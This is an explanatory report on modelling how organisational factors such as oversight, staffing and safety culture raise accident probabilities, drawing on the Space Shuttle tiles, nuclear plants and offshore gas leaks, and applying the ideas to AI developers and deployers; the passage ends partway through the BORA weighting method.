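# Modelling organisational factors in accident risk for AI developers and deployers

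## Organisations, latent weaknesses and accident probabilities

An organisational factor is a property of an organisation that changes how likely its people and equipment are to fail. Examples include oversight, staffing and safety culture (the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats danger in daily work). Accident investigators have long traced disasters to such factors. Since about 1990, risk analysts in nuclear power, offshore oil, shipping and spaceflight have attempted the harder task of estimating their effect in advance, by adding the organisation to models that already gave accident probabilities for the equipment. The same problem now arises for developers, which train and test AI models, and deployers, which use AI systems in their own operations or products. An example is estimating how much a thinly staffed safety team or a rushed release raises the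 chance of an accident.

The overall percentage of failures attributed to people and organisations is a poor starting point for modelling accident risk. Chachere (2005), in *Improving Project Performance by Predicting Engineering Impacts on Operations Failure Risks*, reports that researchers trace 50 to 90 percent of major system failures to human and organisational shortcomings. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* explains the problem with such figures and criticises a study of shipping in Prince William Sound, Alaska, whose analysts had simply assumed that human error causes 80 percent of the risk. An investigator who goes back far enough can find a human decision behind virtually any failure. The share also varies from system to system, and a maintenance mistake may be counted twice, once as human error and once as the technical failure it caused.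 The alternative is to take one kind of accident in one system and work out how much particular decisions change its probability.

### What an accident model estimates

The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the usual definition of risk in 1981. To describe a risk is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, write the answer as a set of triplets:

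R = { ⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩ }, for i = 1, …, n

Here sᵢ is an accident scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its consequences. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the method used to fill in this list.

The average loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls it insufficient for a decision maker who cares more about extreme losses than about typical ones. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 billion have the same average loss, $100,000, but few companies would treat them alike. Analysts therefore often draw a risk curve, which gives the yearly probability of exceeding each level of damage.

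Many of the accidents that matter most have happened rarely or never, and nobody can read their probability off a record. Analysts break a scenario into events for which some evidence exists and join them with a rule of logic:

p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

The last term matters a great deal, because a flood that has disabled one pump has probably disabled the backup pump beside it. The evidence may come from operating records, tests, similar equipment elsewhere (the designers of the first nuclear power stations drew on US Navy submarine reactors) or specialists. Paté-Cornell would consult specialists only on the parts of the problem in which they have real experience. The resulting probabilities are Bayesian, meaning that they express a degree of belief given all the evidence, so they don't require a long run of past accidents.

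NASA's risk estimates were first too pessimistic and then too optimistic before it settled on this approach. During the Apollo programme, analysts used deliberately pessimistic values for subsystems. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that the calculated chance of mission success was so low that the agency turned away from quantitative risk assessment. Before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, the estimates were too optimistic. NASA's experts put the probability of a solid rocket booster failing at 1 in 100,000 per flight without a systems analysis, and analysts who had to use such opinions estimated that the shuttle and crew would be lost once in several thousand flights. Harry Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, reports that managers quoted 1 in 100,000 for a fatal accident of any kind. In 1995 a full assessment,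 which built the probability up from components and subsystems, gave a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230.

### Fault trees, event trees and barriers

A PRA relies mainly on two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts from a failure and breaks it down into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Suppose a ship loses propulsion if its engine fails or if its fuel supply fails, and the fuel supply fails only if the main pump and the backup pump both fail. The tree contains two minimal combinations, the engine alone and the two pumps together. The analyst works out the probability of each and combines them to get the probability that the ship loses propulsion.

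An event tree runs forward in time. It starts from an initiating event and branches wherever something can work or fail. Flehmig and colleagues draw one for a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system there predicts whether leaking gas will pass the flammable limit within 200 seconds, so that operators can intervene early. If the gas does reach the limit, an emergency shutdown triggers automatically. On one path through the tree hydrogen escapes, the AI system misses the danger and the shutdown fails, and the probability of that path is

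P(leak) × P(AI misses | leak) × P(shutdown fails | leak and miss)

where the vertical bar means "given".

The AI warning and the automatic shutdown are barriers. A barrier is anything meant to stop a chain of events from ending in harm, such as a check, an alarm or a sandbox (a software testing environment isolated from the outside world). An ordinary event tree gives each barrier a failure probability, but it doesn't show why the shutdown valve was in bad repair or why the operators had no training.

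### Active failures and latent weaknesses

In work published around 1990, James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguished active failures from latent weaknesses. An active failure is an unsafe act directly linked to the accident, such as a pilot's navigation error. A latent weakness is a flaw in an organisation or system that causes no harm until it combines with other events, which can take months. If a pharmacy stores two drugs in similar packaging on the same shelf, that arrangement is a latent weakness. The active failure occurs when someone in a hurry takes the wrong box.

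Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Each slice is a barrier and each hole is a weakness in it. The holes keep changing in size and position, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices momentarily line up. The model is popular in aviation, medicine and the oil industry, though critics object that people apply it too broadly and with too little support from other models.

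The Swiss cheese model leaves out two quantities needed to estimate an accident probability: how large the holes in the barriers are, and how strongly they are correlated. If the holes were independent, an analyst could multiply the barriers' failure probabilities and would usually get a reassuringly small number. But weak oversight may well enlarge several holes at once, making it what risk analysts call a common cause. Analysts can account for this by making each barrier's failure probability conditional on the latent weakness. The best-known early attempt to trace such a weakness through to an accident concerned the Space Shuttle's heat shield.

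### The Space Shuttle tiles

The study began in 1988, when NASA offered Paté-Cornell the chance to examine some of the shuttle's subsystems, as she recounts in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*. Conversations with the head of mission safety and with astronauts led her to the tiles that keep the shuttle's aluminium skin from melting on re-entry. She and her student Paul Fischbeck analysed the first 33 flights and reported to NASA in December 1990.

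They divided the surface of the craft into zones and estimated four probabilities for each one:

1. that a tile comes off, because debris hits it or because its bond is poor;
2. that neighbouring tiles follow, given that one has gone (the cavity creates turbulence);
3. that heat burns through the skin, given the size of the bare patch;
4. that a critical subsystem under the skin fails, given a burn-through.

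Multiplying the four terms in the sequence gives the risk from a zone, and adding over the zones gives the risk from the whole heat shield. It came to about 1 in 1,000 per flight, or roughly a tenth of the total risk of losing a shuttle. This implies a total of about 1 in 100, which is within the range that the 1995 assessment later produced. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck report in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994) that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of the heat shield risk, and that some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. Because the terms are multiplied, a moderately hot tile above a hydraulic line can add more risk than a very hot one above nothing vital.

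So far the model covers only equipment. Paté-Cornell identified organisational factors by talking to the technicians who maintained the tiles at Kennedy Space Center. Maintenance crews had found a few tiles with very poor bonds. This could happen if the glue dried before anyone applied pressure, and such a tile could still pass the standard pull test. Tile technicians earned a bit less than machinists, so experienced ones tended to move to other jobs. They also worked under heavy pressure to get the shuttle ready for its next flight. At least one had started spitting into the glue to make it cure faster, which risked weakening the bond.

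Put in order, management conditions changed what technicians did, what technicians did changed how likely a tile was to come off, and the loss of a tile changed the chance of losing the craft. With m for the management condition, d for the decision or action, and c for the state of the component, the chain is

P(loss) = Σₘ Σ_d Σ_c P(m) × P(d | m) × P(c | d) × P(loss | c)

where the sums run over every possible state of m, d and c. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let half of all tile work take place under time pressure. Let a technician leave a poor bond in 2 percent of cases under pressure and in 0.5 percent otherwise. And let a tile with a poor bond come off in 1 flight out of 100, against 1 in 10,000 for a sound one. Averaged over the two conditions, 1.25 percent of bonds are poor, and a given tile comes off with probability 0.000224 per flight. Without the time pressure the figure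 is 0.00015, a third lower. The last factor, P(loss | c), multiplies both results equally, so the chance of losing the craft through that tile also falls by a third. A manager could set that gain against the cost of a slower schedule.

The formula assumes that each step depends only on the one before. If hurried managers also cut inspections, then m affects c directly as well as through the technician, and the third term must be P(c | d, m).

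The evidence for the physical steps was fairly good. NASA had kept a map of debris hits for every flight, and when Paté-Cornell laid the maps over one another she saw a cluster of damage under the right wing. It matched the position of a fuel line along the external tank where small pieces of foam insulation had been coming loose. The evidence for the management step came from conversations and observation. Paté-Cornell's account presents low pay and time pressure as causes of poor work but attaches no probability to either. The closest it comes to quantifying the organisational side is an estimate that inspecting the bonds of the most critical tiles, and reinforcing the insulation that could break off and hit them, would cut the tile risk by about 70 percent.

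Part of this advice had an effect. Tile technicians got higher wages, which reduced turnover, and Kennedy used the map of critical tiles to decide where to inspect first. Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) adds that managers there ordered special tests on zones of tiles. But Johnson Space Center, which set the maintenance procedures, decided that the study did not justify changing them. Paté-Cornell and Dillon also point out a structural difficulty: one NASA centre managed the tank insulation and another managed the tiles, although insulation debris was a hazard to the tiles.

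NASA also found the estimate too high and had a contractor redo it. The original study had counted tiles with weak bonds, but the contractor counted tiles lost in flight, and only one had been lost in 68 flights. The estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000, then returned to about 1 in 1,000 after two more tiles came off. Paté-Cornell argues convincingly that weak bonds are more common than lost tiles and so give an analyst more data before a serious failure. Still, the episode shows that a defensible change in what analysts count can change such a result by a factor of three.

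On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after debris had struck its left wing at take-off. The tile study predicted this accident only in part, though people sometimes give it full credit. The study had warned about foam from the tank, but the debris seems to have hit a reinforced carbon panel on the wing's edge, a part that Paté-Cornell says she had generally not looked into. The organisational factors were closer to those in the study. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described intense schedule pressure from an artificial deadline for delivering a module to the International Space Station.

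The accident also can't establish whether 1 in 1,000 was the right figure. At that level of risk, even a 70 percent improvement would show up in accident counts only after thousands of flights.

Paté-Cornell and her colleagues turned the procedure into a general method called SAM, for System–Action–Management. The analyst starts with a risk model of the physical system, then adds the decisions and actions that affect it, and finally the management factors behind those actions. Paté-Cornell and Murphy list the heat shield study as one of three in which they developed the method. The other two concerned the Piper Alpha offshore platform accident and the risks to patients under anaesthesia.

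The hard part is P(d | m), the link from management to behaviour. *The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) offers four models for it. Three describe how a worker forms an intention. A rational worker takes the best option given the incentives, a worker with bounded rationality settles for one that is good enough, and a rule-following worker does what the rules prescribe. The fourth model covers whether the worker then carries out the intention correctly. The choice of model affects what a manager should do. If the technician who spat in the glue was responding to incentives, the remedy is to stop rewarding speed, but training and clearer procedures might do more if he was following a habit of the workshop. The paper illustrates the models with a hypothetical case of hazardous-materials transport, which shows that the calculation is possible but leaves open which model fits real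 workers. More than a decade later, *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis* (Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi, 2007) still complained that without principles rooted in theory and data "all models look equally good, or equally poor".

### A network with one arrow

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck drew their tile model as an influence diagram, which is closely related to the Bayesian networks that many later analysts used. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' states.

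The smallest useful case has two variables and one arrow, from oversight to a barrier. Suppose an analyst believes that oversight at some organisation is weak with probability 0.2. The table for the barrier reads:

| Oversight | Barrier fails | Barrier holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Sound | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The chance that the barrier fails is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028. Among 1,000 such organisations, the barrier would fail on average in 20 of the 200 with weak oversight and 8 of the 800 with sound oversight, or 28 in all.

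An analyst can also use these numbers with Bayes' rule to learn about an organisation from an incident. Suppose the barrier has just failed and nobody yet knows why. Of the 28 organisations where that happens, 20 have weak oversight, so the probability of weak oversight rises from 0.2 to 20/28, or 0.71.

A success changes the estimate much less than a failure does. If the barrier holds, the probability of weak oversight drops only from 0.2 to 0.19. Ten successes in a row bring it down to about 0.09, provided that oversight stays the same throughout and the ten trials are otherwise independent. A short clean record is poor evidence of a sound organisation, because a barrier that fails one time in ten under weak oversight still holds most of the time.

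The result also depends on the analyst's starting probability. If the analyst had initially given weak oversight a probability of 0.05, the same failure would raise it to 0.34. When the starting probability and the table both come from judgement, as they often do for organisations, the 0.71 is only as reliable as that judgement.

According to the National Academies' text, arrows in such diagrams show the direction in which the analyst conditions the probabilities, which need not be the direction of cause. Better oversight would therefore lower the failure rate in the table from 0.028 to 0.01 only if weak oversight causes the barrier to fail. If a shortage of money causes both the weak oversight and the failures, an organisation could reform its oversight without making the barrier more reliable.

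### What developers and deployers control

The network needs different arrows for a developer than for a deployer. A developer chooses the training data and the tests, decides when a model is ready for release, and describes what it can and can't do. A deployer chooses the task, the people who supervise the system, and their training and working hours, and decides when to switch the system off. Flehmig and colleagues make a similar division for the hydrogen station, separating whether the AI system's developers communicate its task and limitations from the operators' competence and the safety culture around them. Operators need both documentation from the developer that discloses the system's limitations and training from the deployer in how to use it.

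In the terms of the tile study, the deployer's management mostly affects the barriers around the AI system. The deployer takes the system's own error rate as given, along with whatever the developer has said about it. The developer's management affects that error rate directly, often long before any accident. Chachere describes this pattern in space missions and drug development, where flaws from the design stage appear in operation. He points out that a PRA can't estimate the upstream engineering organisation's influence on the risk unless it models that organisation. A developer can also have accidents while training or testing a model, and it is then responsible for both the hazard and the barriers.

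Information is also split between the deployer, who sees how the system behaves in use, and the developer, who can change it. Paté-Cornell describes the effect of a similar split in the case of Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers. Ford provided the warranty on the car and Firestone the one on the tyres, which made the pattern of blowouts harder to see. The insurer State Farm noticed the first signals in 1998, but about 150 people had died before Ford reacted. In 2000 Congress passed a law that requires reports of even minor problems to the road-safety regulator. Without a similar legal or contractual duty to report, a deployer may know that an AI system keeps making a certain mistake while the developer still estimates the failure rate from its own tests.

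## How one weakness defeats several barriers in nuclear plants

A nuclear power station has several emergency diesel generators so that its safety systems keep running even if the outside electricity supply and one or two generators fail. In 1999, a reactor operating at full power briefly had no generators available because a switch was in the wrong position on all four. *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, a 2005 review by Ghosh and Apostolakis, lists this event with a similar one from 1995. Workers had disconnected the motors of both core spray pumps for a leak test and failed to reconnect them properly, and nobody noticed for a week. In each case, the same mistake disabled both the main equipment and its backups.

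An organisational weakness can also cause failures in machines that have nothing physical in common. One event in the review gave strong evidence that a single weakness in how the plant set its priorities led to failures in both a start-up boiler and a steam valve. Plant risk models typically leave out common causes that act on dissimilar equipment.

Many of the errors behind such failures are latent. Analysts who studied 48 events at US plants found 270 human errors in 37 of them. Latent errors made up 96 percent of the design errors and 92 percent of the maintenance errors, but only 43 percent of the errors in day-to-day operations.

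### Two barriers under the same oversight

The one-arrow network in the previous section had a single barrier, which failed with probability 0.10 under weak oversight and 0.01 under sound oversight, or 0.028 on average. Suppose the organisation adds a second barrier with the same table. An analyst who treats the two as independent multiplies the averages and gets 0.028 × 0.028 = 0.00078. But both barriers have the same oversight, so the analyst should multiply within each state of oversight and only then take the average:

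P(both fail) = 0.2 × 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00208

This is about 2.7 times as much, and 96 percent of it comes from the organisations with weak oversight. The gap widens with every barrier:

| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with shared oversight | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.00078 | 0.00208 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.000022 | 0.00020 | 9.1 |
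| 4 | 0.0000006 | 0.00002 | 33 |

Extra barriers still help, but much less than they would if barriers failed independently. Testing each barrier separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only measure each barrier's 2.8 percent failure rate.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Once the first barrier has failed, the probability of weak oversight is 0.71, so the second fails with probability 0.71 × 0.10 + 0.29 × 0.01, or about 0.074. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) applies this reasoning to operators who have to perform several actions during an accident. If a crew fails at one step because the procedure is confusing, the analyst should expect a higher chance of failure at the next step that relies on the same procedure. Success at a step lowers the estimated chance of a later error.

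Cheng and colleagues distinguish a shared cause, such as a flawed procedure, from a failure that makes conditions worse, for example by leaving the crew stressed and short of time. Rewriting the procedure would remove the shared cause but would help less when the crew has run out of time.

The calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently once the state of oversight is known. This is reasonable for a weakness such as poor supervision, which makes every component slightly more likely to fail, but too optimistic for an error in a maintenance instruction, which can disable all four generators on the same day.

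### The Work Process Analysis Model

Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994) set out a way to add such shared causes to a plant's existing PRA in *The work process analysis model (WPAM)*. WPAM uses the PRA's minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident, such as the failure of both fuel pumps in the ship example. In a reactor, the accident is usually core damage, and a PRA may contain a great many cut sets. WPAM leaves the cut sets unchanged and recalculates their probabilities.

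The method relies on nuclear plants being highly bureaucratic. Most work follows a fixed sequence of tasks, and the analyst can trace an error back to one of them. The calculation has five steps:

1. Describe each work process. A typical maintenance job goes through prioritisation, planning, scheduling, execution, return of the equipment to its normal state, and documentation.
2. Find which organisational factors bear on each task, starting from a list of 20 drawn up for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and have experts weight them by importance.
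3. Label every failure in a cut set with its work process, its type (such as miscalibration), the unit responsible (such as electrical maintenance) and the component.
4. Compare the labels and score how strongly the failures are linked. Two failures from the same work process score 1 on that label, and two from different processes score 0. On the label for type, two similar human errors score 1.0 and two dissimilar ones 0.5. A human error paired with a hardware fault scores 0.1, and two dissimilar hardware faults score 0.01.
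5. Recalculate the frequency of the cut set, using a higher probability for the second failure if it is linked to the first.

For a cut set with two failures, the last step is

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂|₁

where f₀ is how often the initiating event happens, p₁ is the probability of the first failure, and p₂|₁ is the probability of the second given the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initiating event occurs once in 100 years and that the cut set consists of two miscalibrated sensors, each with probability 0.001. If the sensors are independent, this accident has a frequency of 1 in 100 million per year. If the same team calibrates both by the same process, and p₂|₁ is therefore 0.05, the frequency is 50 times higher.

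Ghosh and Apostolakis report that, in a case study with preliminary estimates, the organisation's common-cause effect could double a plant's core damage frequency. That figure depends on the link scores and the experts' weights, which are both judgements. Scoring dissimilar human errors at 0.2 instead of 0.5 would give a smaller increase, and the case study provides no way to tell which score is right. WPAM's list of cut sets whose failures all pass through one work process is more dependable, because an analyst can check it against the plant's procedures.

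Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi criticises WPAM for not modelling the worker or detailing how an organisational factor leads to an error. An analyst using WPAM can raise the probability of miscalibration because training is poor, but can't say what was wrong with the training or how it misled the technician.

The omega factor, a simpler method from the late 1990s, avoids link scores by splitting a component's failure rate into an inherent part and a part due to the organisation:

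λ = λ_inherent × (1 + ω)

Here ω is the organisational part divided by the inherent part. The method's developers reviewed ten years of event reports on containment spray pumps and attributed 75 percent of the failures to organisational causes such as weak procedures or training, which implies an ω of about 3. This estimate has the advantage of coming from records, but it depends on how investigators assign causes, as do the overall percentages for human error.

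### From safety culture to a technician's error

Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi developed the Socio-Technical Risk Analysis framework (SoTeRiA) to model the missing path from organisational culture to a plant's PRA. In this framework, culture shapes practices such as training and supervision. Those practices shape the safety climate, which is what employees think is expected of them. Both practices and climate affect the state of the people who do safety-critical tasks, and their performance is an input to the PRA. The framework also includes outside influences, such as regulators and business conditions.

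Analysts include human error in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) through human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that someone fails at a task and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, fatigue and training. Analysts usually rate these conditions directly. With SoTeRiA, they would calculate the training rating from how the plant runs its training programme.

A team at the University of Illinois has tried this for one factor, training. *Data-Theoretic Methodology and Computational Platform to Quantify Human Error* (Mohaghegh and Pence, 2018) reports that a 2014 review by INPO, the US nuclear industry's own oversight body, found a plant's training programme "risky". The plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) contained nothing about how training worked, so nobody could say how much the programme added to the chance of an accident.

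In the resulting 2019 study, *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*, Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues built a Bayesian network whose final variable is whether training is good or poor. Training quality depends directly on the training procedures and facilities and on the instructors' performance. These depend on factors such as the instructors' knowledge and the course content, which depend on how the programme was designed.

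Their first data module, DT-BASE, takes its probabilities from published literature and standards. For every arrow in the network, an analyst finds at least three supporting passages and scores each one for the credibility of the source, the strength of the link, and the analyst's own confidence. A scale borrowed from climate science converts words into numbers, such as 0.78 for "likely". The module then averages the strengths, weighting each by credibility times confidence. For the arrow from analysing a job to assessing trainees' skills, three passages with strengths of 0.78, 0.78 and 0.995 gave a weighted average of 0.86.

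These numbers are less grounded in data than they look. One of the 0.78s comes from a government document, more than 30 years old, which explains that a job analysis produces a list of typical tasks. That is a reasonable basis for drawing the arrow, but not for estimating how often a good job analysis leads to a good assessment of skills.

Pence and colleagues combine several causes using a rule called noisy-OR. Each good input has its own independent chance of producing a good result, and the result is poor only if every input fails. In their table, training is poor with probability 0.50 when both the procedures and the instructors are poor. Good procedures multiply that probability by about 0.14 and good instructors by about 0.26, so with both it is 0.50 × 0.14 × 0.26, or roughly 0.02. With this rule, the analyst needs one number per cause instead of one for every combination. But it can't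 represent causes that interact, for example when an excellent instructor is useless without a simulator.

The full network gave a probability of 0.0296 that training is poor. It did not include cultural factors, management's attitude to training or the time students have available, except through an allowance for missing causes.

### What the plant's own reports added

The second module, DT-SITE, uses the plant's own records. Nuclear plants keep a database of problems that staff report, called the corrective action programme, and the researchers had one year of entries from one plant. They searched about 15,000 entries for keywords from the network and counted how often the keywords appeared, alone and together. They calculated the probability of a factor by dividing the number of entries that mention it by the total number of entries. They then ran these counts through the network and got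 a probability of poor training of 0.00023, less than a hundredth of the estimate from the literature.

The two numbers probably don't measure the same thing. The literature estimate concerns whether the parts of a programme are good, and the keyword estimate reflects how often people blame training when they write up a problem. A plant whose staff seldom recognise training as a cause would look better on the second measure. Pence and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They explain that an analyst needs the true number of incidents to which training contributed, divided by the number of times operators had to act, but they had neither figure.

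They nevertheless used Bayes' rule to combine the two estimates, treating them as independent evidence about one unknown probability, and got a distribution with a median of 0.0039. The assumptions behind that result are hard to defend. The keywords came from the literature model, so the estimates aren't fully independent. To set the uncertainty, the researchers also assumed that estimates would lie between 0.005 and 0.1, but the keyword estimate is less than a twentieth of that range's lower limit. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of 129, it would be sensible to find out why before averaging them.

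The last step ranks the causes by how much the probability of poor training would fall if one of them were certainly good:

| Factor made certainly good | Fall in the probability of poor training |
| --- | --- |
| Programme design | 26.8% |
| Training procedures and facilities | 25.7% |
| Instructor performance | 21.5% |
| Training content | 12.0% |
| Training records system | 10.3% |
| Job and task analysis | 1.9% |

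Programme design ranks first even though it is several arrows away from the result. It affects both the procedures and the instructors, so it is a common cause, like oversight in the two-barrier example. However, the team calculated the ranking from the literature model alone. They could use the plant's reports only to update the final probability.

Pence and colleagues say that their numbers are only for demonstration. They also hadn't yet worked out how to convert training quality into the ratings used in human reliability analysis, so the study doesn't show how much poor training adds to the risk of core damage, a question the 2014 review had left open.

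### Factors that feed back on each other

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, but organisations contain many feedback loops. For example, people are careful after an incident, but as months pass without another, they gradually shift their attention to production, and the next incident becomes more likely. System dynamics simulates such cycles. The analyst writes an equation for how each quantity changes from one period to the next, given the current values of the others, and a computer calculates the values for each period in turn.

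In the two-barrier example, suppose the probability of weak oversight is 0.05 just after an incident and rises by 0.05 a year. The chance that both barriers fail then rises nearly sevenfold in seven years, from about 0.0006 to about 0.004, with no change to the equipment. An analyst who assumed that oversight was constant would have taken those seven years without an incident as evidence that it was sound.

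*Incorporating organizational factors into Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) of complex socio-technical systems* (Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh, 2009) combines system dynamics with a Bayesian network, a fault tree and a diagram of accident sequences, and applies them to airline maintenance. In Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi's earlier version, the simulation covered safety culture, financial stress and the condition of individual workers, while separate risk software handled the maintenance work and the aircraft. A hybrid model like this can trace the effect of a budget cut on the aircraft several years later.

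The extra equations also need evidence, and there is little of it. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for US utilities, sponsored a dynamic model of eight kinds of plant process. Its developers got the model to match relationships that experts had assumed, but they had little way to check those relationships against experience because plants didn't collect the necessary data.

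### Regulation without a probability

Regulators have mostly dealt with a plant's organisation outside the PRA. When Ghosh and Apostolakis wrote in 2005, the NRC's oversight programme had three topics that applied across all the others: human performance, a working environment in which staff can raise safety concerns, and how well the plant finds and fixes problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency offered reviews of a plant's safety culture by outside experts. Neither approach required assigning probabilities to organisational factors.

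The NRC used this approach after severe damage was discovered at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Boric acid from leaking nozzles had eaten away about 70 pounds of steel from the lid of the reactor vessel, and in places only a thin stainless steel liner was holding back the pressure. The leak had gone on for several years. Air filters kept clogging and crews couldn't clean all the deposits off the lid, but nobody connected these signs. In late 2001 the NRC was preparing to order a shutdown for inspection, but the operator persuaded it to wait until February 2002. The plant's own investigators blamed too little focus on safety and a corrective action programme that treated symptoms, and they noted that senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety.

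Before the reactor could restart, the operator had to show the NRC that its organisation was effective and that a list of programmes worked adequately, including corrective action, internal audits and the handling of boric acid. The NRC could impose these requirements without knowing whether weak oversight had made the accident two or ten times more likely. However, the procedure did not provide a way to find the weakness before the acid caused damage.

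Plant risk models still mostly omit organisational factors. In 2019, Pence and colleagues wrote that neither probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) nor human reliability analysis explicitly included models of how organisations perform. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues wrote that analysts commonly estimate each human error separately and adjust for dependence afterwards. They mentioned organisational factors as a possible addition to their own network.

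There are practical reasons for this. Few data connect organisational factors to failures, and experts don't agree on a method. An organisation can also change faster than its equipment, through a new manager or a reorganisation, so a careful assessment may soon be out of date. In addition, US plants and their regulator have built their procedures around conventional PRA, and Pence and colleagues added modules to it partly because replacing it would take so much time and money.

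The models already include the organisation's effect on individual components, because analysts take failure rates from operating experience, and a badly run plant records more pump failures. Adding a separate penalty for poor management would count the same failures twice. However, multiplying these rates can still underestimate the chance that components fail together. In the two-barrier example, the average of 0.028 already reflects weak oversight, but squaring it gives a result that is too low by a factor of 2.7.

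## Scoring an organisation to adjust the rate of offshore gas leaks

Failure rates from operating experience already include the effect of an average organisation. To model a particular organisation, a risk analyst therefore needs to estimate only how far it differs from that average. Norwegian researchers applied this idea to gas leaks on offshore platforms. These leaks can cause major fires and explosions, but they happen often enough for analysts to estimate their rate. Vinnem and Røed (2012), in *Analysis of HC leaks in 2010*, found an average of 14 hydrocarbon leaks a year in the process areas of Norwegian installations from 2008 to 2011.

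According to *Activity based risk analysis for process plant operations* (2016), about half of gas leaks are related to work by operations or maintenance staff. The standard offshore analysis nevertheless calculates leak frequency from the amount of equipment alone. Two platforms with the same number of valves get the same estimate, even if crews on one of them open the valves for maintenance twice as often.

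BORA (Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis), a research project that began in 2003, added people's work and working conditions to risk analysis. *Operational risk analysis* (Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues, 2007) describes the method and the case studies in which it was tried, with help from the oil companies Statoil and ConocoPhillips. BORA was one of several such attempts; Zhen and Vinnem also list the Organizational Risk Influence Model of 2001.

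### A valve in the wrong position

The BORA team read investigation reports on past leaks and sorted the causes into six groups, such as corrosion, design errors and mistakes during maintenance. For each cause, the analyst draws the barriers that could still prevent a leak and uses a fault tree to work out how likely each barrier is to fail.

One of their examples is a technician who inspects a flowline (a pipe carrying oil and gas from a well) and leaves a valve in the wrong position. The only barrier is the technician's own check of the work. Haugen and colleagues assume 28 inspections a year, with a misplaced valve after 0.3 percent of them. The technician skips the check 1 percent of the time and otherwise overlooks the valve 33 percent of the time, so the barrier fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.67 = 0.337. The leak frequency is

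28 × 0.003 × 0.337 = 0.0283 per year

or about one leak in 35 years. All these inputs are industry averages, and the next step is to adjust them for the platform.

### Grades, weights and multipliers

BORA lists 30 influencing factors. Some are organisational, such as supervision, communication and work practice (whether people follow procedures or take shortcuts). Others concern the person, the task or the equipment. The analyst picks the factors that affect a given error, and each one gets a weight for its importance and a grade for its condition on the platform.

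The grades run from A, the best standard in the industry, through C, the average, to F, the worst practice. To turn them into multipliers, experts first decide how low and how high the probability of the error could go. If the limits are a fifth of the average and five times the average, an A has a multiplier of 0.2 and an F a multiplier of 5. The analyst draws straight lines between those points and C:

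| Grade | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplier | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 5 |

The adjusted probability is

P_adjusted = P_average × Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of factor i, Qᵢ is its multiplier, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose an error has an average probability of 0.01 and depends on three factors with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The platform gets an F on the most important factor, a C on the next and an A on the last. Then

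P_adjusted = 0.01 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.01 × 2.84 = 0.0284

The F contributes 2.5 of the 2.84. Raising it to a C would reduce the probability from 0.0284 to 0.0084, while lowering the A to a C would only increase it to 0.03. Bad grades change the result more than good ones because the multiplier can rise by 4 above the average but fall by only 0.8 below it. If the experts had chosen limits of a tenth and ten times the average, the same three grades would have given a probability of 0.053.

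In the valve example, Haugen and colleagues give the platform a D, a slightly poor grade, for time pressure, work practice and the human-machine interface (for example, how well the valves are labelled), and a C for everything else. The three Ds triple the leak frequency to 0.0842 per year, or one leak in 12 years, partly because time pressure makes the technician more likely to put the valve in the wrong position, skip the check and overlook the mistake.

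They also calculated the effect of having a second person check the valve. With average grades, the second check cuts the leak frequency by a factor of 5, to 0.0056. With the poor grades, the reduction is only a factor of 3, to 0.0270, because the checker works under the same time pressure and reads the same labels.

### Where the weights and grades come from

To set the weights, workshop participants each rate the importance of every factor at 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 points, then agree on a group rating. The analyst divides each agreed rating by the sum of the ratings to get that factor's weight. For the failure to carry out a required check by a second person, one group gave work practice a weight of 0.45, supervision 0.27, communication 0.18 and time pressure 0.09.

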